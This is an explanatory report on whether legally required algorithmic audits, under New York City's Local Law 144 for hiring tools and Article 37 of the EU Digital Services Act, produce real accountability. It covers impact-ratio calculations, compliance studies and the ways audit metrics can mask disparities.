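# Do legally mandated algorithmic audits produce real accountability?

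## How is a mandated audit supposed to produce accountability, and which laws require one?

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an algorithmic system, or of the controls around it, against stated criteria, ending in a report. The system might rank job applicants or recommend videos. Until recently, audits happened when a company wanted one or when journalists and academics managed to test a system from outside, but some laws now require them. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools without a yearly bias audit. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo and pay for a yearly independent audit.

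Both laws rest on the hope that a company that has to let an outsider examine its algorithm will end up answering for what the algorithm does. That hope is reasonable, since investors rely on financial audits in much the same way. But several of the steps between an auditor's report and a better algorithm can fail.

### What counts as an audit

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often to determine whether it meets criteria set in advance. They compare it with car regulation. American manufacturers must disclose their vehicles' miles per gallon, and the Environmental Protection Agency can audit that disclosure by checking the figure.

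Much depends on who conducts the audit. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when an employer tests the screening software it rents from a vendor. A third-party auditor neither makes nor uses the system, but may be less independent than the label suggests, because the audited company may still choose and pay the auditor. Cen and Alur therefore call a hired outsider an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for people the company does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. New York and the EU both mandate third-party audits in the looser sense, but not in Cen and Alur's.

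In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the audited company, or if the company pays it under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Such safeguards might include banning the auditor from selling the same client other services, making it legally liable for false assurance, or having the government select it. If a company pays an outside auditor without such safeguards, they class the result as self-assessment. All six authors worked at BABL AI, a firm that has carried out audits under Local Law 144, so they know the industry from the inside and have an interest in its reputation.

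Lam and colleagues also separate audits from risk and impact assessments. An impact assessment can end in an open-ended list of concerns, but an audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. New York's bias audit fits this definition poorly, since no result counts as a fail. Lam and colleagues address this by writing criteria for how the tool's effect on different groups was assessed, so that the auditor can pass or fail the assessment regardless of its numerical results.

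An auditor can test the system itself (direct assessment) or examine evidence of how well the company ran its own tests (indirect verification). Lam and colleagues build their framework on indirect verification, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because an auditor who runs the tests ends up judging its own work. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. A verifier who sees only what the company hands over can find the paperwork in order and miss a fault in the software.

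### What counts as accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor, who has to explain its conduct, and a forum, which can question the explanation, pass judgement on it and impose consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a professional board. This widely used definition is narrower than what people often mean by "accountability", which is little more than openness.

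On this definition, an audit cannot produce accountability by itself. Its report provides part of the explanation, or a check on it, but someone else has to make the judgement and be able to impose consequences.

The two laws rely on different forums. *Local Law 144* relies on the job seeker. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how New York employers responded to the law, explains that published audits are meant to let applicants make informed choices, and so give employers and vendors a reason to use fairer tools. An applicant who dislikes an audit can apply elsewhere, but losing one applicant is a mild penalty for most employers. The DSA relies on a regulator, the European Commission, which has investigators and can impose fines. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules for platform audits, describes them as one of several sources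 of information for supervisors.

Lam and colleagues also raise a worry, taken from the accounting scholar Michael Power, about a "regress of mistrust". When outsiders cannot see how an auditor reached its conclusion, they must decide whether to trust the auditor before they can decide whether to trust the company, so someone has to audit the auditor. Public bodies such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States do this for financial auditing, but algorithmic auditing has much less oversight of this kind.

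### Six steps from audit to better system

If the hope behind these laws is sound, six things have to happen.

1. **The law covers the system.** If a company can define its tool out of the law's scope, there will be no audit to read.
2. **Someone examines the system competently.** The auditor needs skill, access and criteria that bear on the harm in question.
3. **The examiner is independent.** An auditor who fears losing the client has a reason to look less hard or to write more gently.
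4. **The reported result is true.** This applies to the whole set of published audits as well as to each one. If companies release the flattering audits and keep the others, every published number may be correct and the overall picture still false.
5. **Someone with power acts on it.** That could be a regulator, a court, a large customer or the company's own board.
6. **The system improves.** Fewer people suffer the harm that prompted the law. Better documentation alone does not count.

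An audit produces accountability only if all six steps work, so the process as a whole is more likely to fail than any single step. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 53% of audits would succeed (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent. For example, an examination is more likely to be weak when the company has picked a compliant examiner. But the calculation shows why a law can achieve little even if each of its clauses looks sound.

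An audit may improve a system before anyone conducts it. A vendor that expects customers to see its audit ratios may fix its tool beforehand, without any regulator having to act. That would count as success, because the system improved. But this deterrence depends on the other steps, since the vendor must believe that an auditor would find the fault, that the finding would become public, and that someone would care.

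### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

New York's audits turn on one piece of arithmetic. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio of a group is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group:

impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

The men, as the most favoured group, have a ratio of 1. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, their ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. *Null Compliance* stresses that the four-fifths rule is a convention and not really a rule. A low ratio raises a presumption of disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that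 turns away one group more often than another, and invites further investigation, but it does not settle a case.

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the cut-off to the employer, so there is no selection rate to compute. For these tools, the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, uses a scoring rate instead. The auditor finds the median score for the whole sample, then calculates the share of each group that scored above it. In one of the rule's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is therefore 0.447 / 0.543, or 0.82.

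The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined table can expose gaps that the separate ones hide. In another of the rule's examples, a tool that screens résumés, the lowest ratio is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race or ethnicity, both above four-fifths, but the ratio for Native American and Alaska Native women is 0.789. The tool selected 7 of only 17 such applicants, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. For small groups, the rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must justify the omission and still report the number of applicants and their rate.

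### Local Law 144

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is barely four pages long. The council passed it in November 2021, the mayor returned it unsigned, and it took effect in January 2023. The city began enforcing it that July, after two rounds of draft rules.

The law applies to automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer or employment agency may not use one for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has conducted a bias audit of it within the past year. A job counts as in the city if it is based at an office there, even part time, or if it is fully remote but attached to an office there. The requirement also covers tools used for early screening. The employer is responsible for ensuring that the audit is done. The vendor that built the tool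 has no duty to audit it, although the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, confirms that a vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use.

The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. Several employers can share one audit if each has contributed its own data, or if the employer relying on it has never used the tool before. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain why. The city sets no standards for test data. It also keeps no list of approved auditors, but the rule disqualifies anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, anyone employed by the employer or vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

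Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit results on the employment section of its website, or link to one there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people left out of the calculations because their sex or race was unknown. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

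Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and creates no duty to fix a tool that does badly. The department says in its answers that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit finds. In the "culture fit" example in the department's rule, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The city attached no comment to that figure. Under this law, an employer could publish such a table and keep using the tool.

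That employer could still face consequences for a bad number, but not under Local Law 144 itself. Federal, state and city rules against discrimination still apply, the audit law preserves any right a candidate has to sue, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The law penalizes a missing audit, a missing summary or a missing notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day on which an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and failures of notice count separately. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 for each of 365 days), but notes that the law does not specify whether violations multiply by system, applicant or job posting.

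### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The European law is much more demanding. Under the Council of the European Union's text of the DSA, it applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each service by formal decision and publishes the list, so a platform cannot quietly decide that it is out of scope, as a New York employer can.

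Companies on the list must also assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design or use of their services. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which may include changing a recommender system. Each year, auditors check whether the company met these duties, complied with the rest of the DSA's due-diligence chapter and kept any promises it made under the Act's codes of conduct.

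Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's online copy of the chapter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the company to pay for the audit, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions, and refrain from undermining the work. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the preceding twelve months and must promise not to do so in the following twelve. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years running, and its fee may not depend on the result. Under the Commission's delegated regulation, the company itself checks the candidates against the independence rules, selects one and signs the contract, which it must attach to the audit report.

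The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The standard is "reasonable assurance", a financial auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Article 8 of the regulation, available on the EU's official law database, EUR-Lex, sets out how these conclusions determine the overall audit opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the legal duties negative, even if the platform met all the others. If the evidence does not permit a conclusion, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which means giving no conclusion and explaining why.

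A duty to take "reasonable" measures against harm to elections is harder to quantify than a selection rate. The regulation therefore has auditors start from the benchmarks that the company itself uses to monitor its compliance, which means the company helps set the standard it is audited against. The auditor designs the method without interference and may criticise those benchmarks. But if it finds that the company met them and only doubts the benchmarks themselves, it should conclude "positive with comments".

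If the auditor's opinion is less than fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable, and the company must adopt an implementation report within a month setting out what it will do. The company may decline a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative steps it has taken to deal with the breach. The audit reports go to the Commission and the national regulator, and the company must publish them within three months, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The public version may leave out confidential information.

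A negative audit opinion does not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it must first show the company its preliminary conclusions and then make its own finding that the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. It can also question the auditors, inspect premises, demand explanations of algorithms and appoint its own auditors. An auditor that gives misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 1% of its annual income or turnover.

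### The two laws side by side

| | Local Law 144 (New York City) | DSA Article 37 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool for jobs in the city; they judge for themselves whether their tool qualifies | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once the Commission designates them |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The employer or the tool's vendor, in practice; the city approves no auditors | The audited company, subject to rules on conflicts of interest |
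| Criteria | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race/ethnicity and both combined; no threshold | Compliance with the DSA's due-diligence duties and code commitments, starting from the company's own benchmarks |
| What the company publishes | A summary of rates, ratios and data sources, on its own website | The audit report and implementation report, minus confidential parts |
| Must it remedy a bad result? | No, though discrimination law still applies | It must respond within a month and may decline recommendations with reasons; the underlying duties still bind |
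| Penalty | Up to $500 for a first violation, then $500 to $1,500, for lacking an audit, summary or notice | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover, if the Commission itself finds a breach |

The difference in what each law treats as an offence matters more than the difference in size. In New York the offence is failing to measure, whereas in the EU a company can break the law by handling a risk badly, and the audit is one way for the regulator to find out. That gives the European audit a clear route to a forum with power, at least on paper. New York's audit has a clearer measure, since anyone can check an impact ratio with simple division, while few outsiders could judge whether a platform's measures against election interference were proportionate.

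### The AI Act and other duties

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, requires providers to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks the system against requirements on matters such as safety, data and human oversight. Cen and Alur list two possible assessors: the provider itself, or a "notified body", an outside organisation with official authorisation. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted, providers themselves assess systems for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, so a hiring tool that requires an outside auditor in New York will not require one under the Act. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside certification, such as many medical devices.

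These high-risk duties also do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment delayed the date for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and moved a second date to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal critic who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, called the changes more cosmetic than real and concluded that the EU had mainly given itself more time.

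Few of the other binding duties in force require an outsider to examine the algorithm. Cen and Alur's 2024 list, which they do not present as complete, includes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, under which organisations assess their own high-risk data processing before they begin, and a Canadian directive that has federal bodies answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation before using an automated decision system. California's privacy law provides for yearly cybersecurity audits of some businesses, but these cover data security, not the quality of decisions. Apart from the newer rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), Local Law 144 and Article 37 are the clearest legal requirements for an outsider to audit a commercial algorithm, and the ones with a long enough record to examine.

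New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), published in September, found that enacted AI legislation around the United States was still limited in number and reach. More audit mandates may follow. The city council has since held a hearing on a bill, Introduction 2602, that would require third-party validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the bill could amount to a system of prior approval and would also cover low-risk software. The Chamber wants the council to limit the requirement to clearly defined high-risk uses and to replace mandatory approval with risk assessment and documentation.

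## How many of the companies covered comply?

In the EU, 23 of the 25 online services that owed an audit report in 2025 had published one by December of that year. There is no comparable figure for New York. Researchers have found very few audits posted by employers there, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether an employer that hasn't posted one is breaking Local Law 144 or simply doesn't use a tool the law covers.

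Complying here means only getting the audit and publishing it. A platform whose auditor finds that it breached several DSA duties still complies if it publishes the report.

### Searching as a job seeker would

The best evidence on New York comes from *Null Compliance*, in which 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job applicant might. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers they had identified that summer in a pilot search for audits. They removed firms far from New York and drew 391 employers at random from the rest.

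The students worked from 24 October to 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and recorded anything that might plausibly be an audit or a notice. The researchers then discarded the false positives. Only 31% of the documents that students had recorded as possible audit reports were actual audit reports. Finally, Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers twice to ask what the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

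Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice telling candidates about the tool. Only 11 had posted both in a form that matched the researchers' reading of the law. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, the researchers found 14 audits and 12 notices.

These counts could be too low or too high. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see any notices that employers emailed to applicants, which the law allows. They also missed two audits that came to light among the 26 employers that answered the emails, and they may have missed others among the 365 that did not answer. But including employers from the pilot search probably raised the count. The sample also leans towards the professional jobs that Cornell graduates take, and a retailer hiring thousands of hourly workers may use quite different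 software.

The 26 replies are few and come from employers that chose to respond. Twenty-three said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but none had to show how it had reached that view, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging it. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply. A count of published audits misses this effect of the law.

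### The same tool, with and without an audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to say what it means for a tool to "substantially assist" human judgment. Under its rule, a tool qualifies if the employer does any one of the following with the tool's output, such as a score or a ranking:

- relies on it alone, with no other factor considered;
- uses it as one of several criteria, but gives it more weight than any other;
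- uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human decisions.

Suppose two banks score job applicants with the same software, so any bias in the software is the same at both. The first bank gives the score 40% of the weight in its hiring decision, and gives an interview and a work sample 30% each. It needs a yearly audit because the score counts for more than any other criterion. The second bank gives the interview 40% and the score and work sample 30% each, so it needs no audit. It would also need none if it weighted all three equally.

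Applicants cannot see these weights. They are in an internal policy, if the bank has written them down, and the bank can change them at any time. The law would probably cover the second bank if it also used the score alone to reject half the applicants before the interviews, but applicants could not see that either.

Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* warned about this while the rule was still a draft. The research institute, some of whose staff later worked on *Null Compliance*, argued that the department was defining the tools more narrowly than the council had intended. A narrow definition lets an employer avoid the audit by describing its process differently and changing nothing else, although it also gives employers a reason to rely less on automated scores.

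Some employers seem to have found the test confusing. Several posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, but this does not exempt them from the law, because the second and third parts of the test can still apply. Another published a bias audit and prefaced it with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

### Null compliance

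Regulators commonly let companies judge for themselves whether a rule applies to them, but this causes more trouble when a law depends on the public noticing missing audits. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the resulting gap in public knowledge. Outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer is violating the law, because they don't know whether it was required to have one.

The study gives seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing. Under the city's rules, they have very different legal consequences.

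| Why the search found nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated employment decision tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not apply | Only if it has judged wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but withholds it to limit its legal risk | Yes |
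| It has an audit but notifies candidates by email or post | Not as regards the notice |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rule requires a clear and conspicuous place |

Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the students' data don't show how many of the 267 used tools that it covers. If all of them did, the compliance rate was 5%. If one in ten did, or about 27 employers, it was roughly half. If only those 14 did, it was 100%. Even the 14 may not all be covered, because a cautious company, or one that wants to look good, may post an audit that the law doesn't require.

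People still misread the figure. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency in Barcelona, describes the 391 as "covered employers", of which only 5% posted audits, but nobody has established that the law covered them.

Perfect compliance is nonetheless hard to believe. Surveys suggest that AI recruitment tools are widespread, and large employers have said publicly that they cannot manage without software of some kind. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, said in a comment on the draft rule that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, about 29 per position, and needed data analytics to process them. The comment is posted on DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. It does not say whether the analytics would meet the three-part test, and plenty of hiring software only schedules interviews or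 stores résumés. But auditors have told researchers that some clients paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then did not post it, so at least some of the companies with no posted audit are breaking the law, though no one outside the companies can say how many.

### A longer search, and a second year

The Cornell study used a sample. In a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to find every bias audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The team, which included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They used each audit they found to look for others by the same auditor.

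The researchers collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only 31 organisations had posted these reports, and some were software vendors, which the law does not require to post anything. The city keeps no central collection, so the researchers may have missed some reports. They also lost one that disappeared from its website before anyone had saved a proper copy.

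Gerchick and colleagues found audits for roughly ten firms, or about 2%, of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They compare this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap between the two figures does not measure noncompliance, because much applicant tracking software would not meet the three-part test and some of the companies may have had no relevant jobs in New York.

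Of the 25 reports the team found from 2023, only 13 had a successor from 2024, although the audit is supposed to be yearly. This is the closest thing to a measure of non-compliance, because these organisations knew about the law, had found an auditor and, in most cases, accepted that they owed an audit. The other 12 may still have innocent explanations. An employer might have stopped using the tool or given its score less weight, and a vendor might have decided not to pay for a second audit because it never owed one. Some successors might also have appeared after the search ended. Even so, if about half the reports lapse after a year among organisations that published, compliance among the rest is unlikely to be high.

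There does not seem to be a more recent count. *Applied and Filtered*, which appeared in August 2026, still relied on these two. The state's December 2025 review of enforcement called the city's efforts "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That review assessed the regulator, however, and does not establish how many companies the law covers.

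### Who publishes under the DSA

Compliance is much easier to count in Europe, because anyone can check the reports against the Commission's list of designated services. The law applies once a service has enough users, regardless of how the company describes its own decisions. In November 2025 the Commission reviewed the threshold and found that it still worked well, according to *The European Commission has published its first report under Article 91* by UKE, the Polish telecoms regulator. The Commission was assessing its own system, but a user count at least gives it something definite to check.

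All 19 services that the Commission named first have published two rounds of reports, as Albert (2025) noted in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. Another six were due to publish their first report in 2025, and four had done so by December. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) identifies the other two as Temu, a shopping platform, and XNXX.com, a pornography site. KPMG audits some of the platforms, which gives it an interest in how the system looks, but publication is easy to verify, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* names the same two exceptions.

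Temu and XNXX.com may not have been late. The DSA's extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so for Temu, designated on 31 May 2024, they began around the end of September. If Temu's first audit covered a full year and the company then took the three months allowed for publication, the report could have come out as late as the end of December 2025. For XNXX.com, designated on 10 July 2024, the same calculation gives February 2026. So 23 out of 25, or 92%, is a low estimate of compliance in that round, and the true figure may have been 100%.

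*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described reports from the third round on 1 December 2026. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, linked to a list of the year's reports and built a searchable library of the audits, the platforms' own risk assessments and their responses to the auditors. A team studying New York had to spend hundreds of hours on 44 reports before it could begin comparing them.

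The European Commission is still adding services to the list of those covered. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Each will have to be audited, and anyone will be able to check whether the audit is published.

### Does a public list explain the difference?

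The Commission has named the companies covered in the EU, which makes it possible to count those that fail to publish. New York could do the same by drawing up a list. It is harder to establish whether a list also makes more companies publish, because New York's real compliance rate is unknown and the two laws differ in several other ways.

Company size may help explain compliance with the DSA. A service with 45 million European users usually has lawyers and money, and journalists watch it closely. But size does not seem to be enough, given that only about ten of the Fortune 500 had posted an audit in New York. That comparison is weak, though, because many of those companies may not have been required to post one. Size does not seem to be necessary either. Wikipedia, which a non-profit foundation runs, published its DSA audits, and so did Stripchat, an adult video site with far fewer resources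 than Google or Meta.

Penalties are a stronger alternative explanation. A platform with worldwide turnover of $10 billion risks a fine of up to $600 million under the DSA, over a thousand times the theoretical yearly maximum for a New York employer. New York employers also have more to gain from withholding an audit. Nobody receives the audit unless the employer posts it, so withholding a bad result keeps it from regulators and from rejected applicants who might sue. A platform must send its audit to the Commission whether or not it publishes a copy, so withholding the public copy would hide little from the one body that can fine it, and would itself be an offence.

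The regulators also differ in their powers and in how actively they enforce the law. According to *Null Compliance*, Local Law 144 does not empower the city's department to look for unaudited tools on its own initiative. Enforcement relied on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it came out in 2024. Candidates can hardly complain about a missing audit if they don't know that the employer used a tool. The Commission, by contrast, had sent 58 formal requests for information under the DSA by the time of KPMG's analysis, and 15 of them had led to investigations. Its one fine, €120 million for X, concerned advertising transparency and misleading verification badges. The Commission had not yet had to punish a company for failing to publish an audit, but the platforms had good reason to think that it was paying attention.

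New York may soon provide a better test, because the department that enforces Local Law 144 has changed while the law has stayed the same. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He can issue subpoenas, so the department has more power than the text of the law suggests, and WilmerHale advises companies to take stock of their automated employment decision tools now. If many more audits appear over the next year or two, under the same definitions and with no list, that would suggest that active enforcement can substantially increase compliance. If hardly any appear, the case for changing the definition becomes stronger.

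New York City's own agencies report the algorithmic tools they use each year under a separate measure, Local Law 35. Although every agency is known, there is no compliance rate, because nobody has an independent list of the tools. In August 2026 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, City & State (2026) reported. The city's technology office replied that its latest report had documented a record number of tools, but that number does not show how many the agencies left out.

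Compliance seems to depend on whether outsiders can see what brings a system under the law, not just on whether a list of companies exists. Under the DSA, the Commission names the same services that auditors examine. Reddit, for example, is on the list and gets the audit. If New York published a list of every large employer in the city, it would still not know which of them used a scoring tool or how much weight they gave to the scores.

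*Null Compliance* proposes that the law cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and that employers publish their audits in a common format in one place. Both banks in the earlier example would then need an audit. The city would still have to find out who uses such software, but it could ask vendors for their customers' names, and a customer could no longer avoid an audit by saying that the score counts for only 30%.

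## What do New York's hiring audits measure, and what do they miss?

A Local Law 144 audit measures how much more often a hiring tool favours one sex, race or ethnic group than another. It does not measure whether the tool picks good employees, and it may not show how the tool affects applicants to the employer that posted the audit. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the problems come from the records auditors rely on and from a rule that tests scoring tools at a cut-off few employers have reason to use.

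### How auditors calculate the ratios

To calculate the impact ratios, an auditor needs to know only how many people in each group applied and how many of them the tool advanced or, if it gives scores, placed above the median of the whole sample. If the tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for every type. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's résumé-screening example, the calculation excludes 250 applicants whose sex or race was unknown and includes about 2,600 whose data was known. In its first draft, the department had auditors of scoring tools compare the groups' average scores instead of using the median, but it dropped that method after public comments.

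An auditor can do all this from a spreadsheet of past results without ever running the tool. Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires at least "black-box" access, which lets the auditor choose the system's inputs and see its outputs. The auditor could then submit the same résumé twice, changing only one detail, and see whether the score changes. The rule allows such tests but does not require them.

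### Why the median can mislead

The median test shows what would happen if the employer advanced the top half of its applicants. Many employers are far more selective. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job, and 50 in each group score above the median. The employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, of whom 15 come from group A and 5 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
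|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Reached the top 20 | 15 (15%) | 5 (5%) | 0.33 |

The employer would publish the 1.0, although people in group A were three times as likely to get an interview.

A ratio calculated at the median can miss a disparity when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) worked through a case in which two groups have the same average and median but different spreads. The ratio at the median stays at 1.0 however much the spreads differ. But a high cut-off favours the group with the more spread-out scores, because it has more people at the very top, and a low cut-off favours the other group.

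The study also had real data from a recruitment company, which had scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100 with ten models and passed those above 50. Testing each model for gender and for ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the same groups, if any, fell below four-fifths at the median and at the company's real cut-off. In three others, a group fell below four-fifths at the real cut-off but not at the median, though in one of these the ratios were close, at 0.786 and 0.800. In the clearest case, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the remaining comparison, a group fell below four-fifths at the median but not at the real cut-off.

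So the median was usually right for this company. But the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the two tests should agree best, and an employer that advances the top tenth of applicants has less reason to trust the median. If an employer uses a fixed cut-off, Filippi and colleagues would calculate the ratio there. If it doesn't, they suggest averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. They worked at Holistic AI, which later produced about a fifth of the published audit reports, so they were criticizing a metric they would have to use.

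### Whose applicants are in the data?

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real candidates, and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

An employer's audit may use historical data pooled from other companies if the employer contributed some of its own. The rule sets no minimum share, as auditors from the firm BNH.AI pointed out in a 2023 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. As written, it would let an employer that supplied 1% of the records post the result as its own audit. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. In 62% of the audits, they could not identify the job either.

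Pooling can also make a disparity disappear. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for another. The impact ratio is 0.5 in each job, against women in the first and against men in the second. Across both jobs, the tool advances 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.0.

The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which used records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all of them using online games that applicants played. Across the whole pool, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the ratio for every other racial group was also above 0.8. But of the 772 individual positions with enough data on Black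 applicants, 10.6% had a ratio for them below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

The pymetrics records end in December 2022, before Local Law 144 took effect, and many of the applicants lived outside the United States, so this was not an audit under the law. But the city's résumé example similarly pools data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not distinguish between pooled and position-level ratios. An auditor could therefore follow the guidance and report the 0.90 ratio.

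Some audits posted by different employers contained identical results. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" and think the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue probably drew on the same analyses. This is not necessarily a violation, since the rule permits pooling data, but a job seeker comparing two of these employers could unknowingly be looking at the same numbers twice. All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, so the practice may not be common among other auditors.

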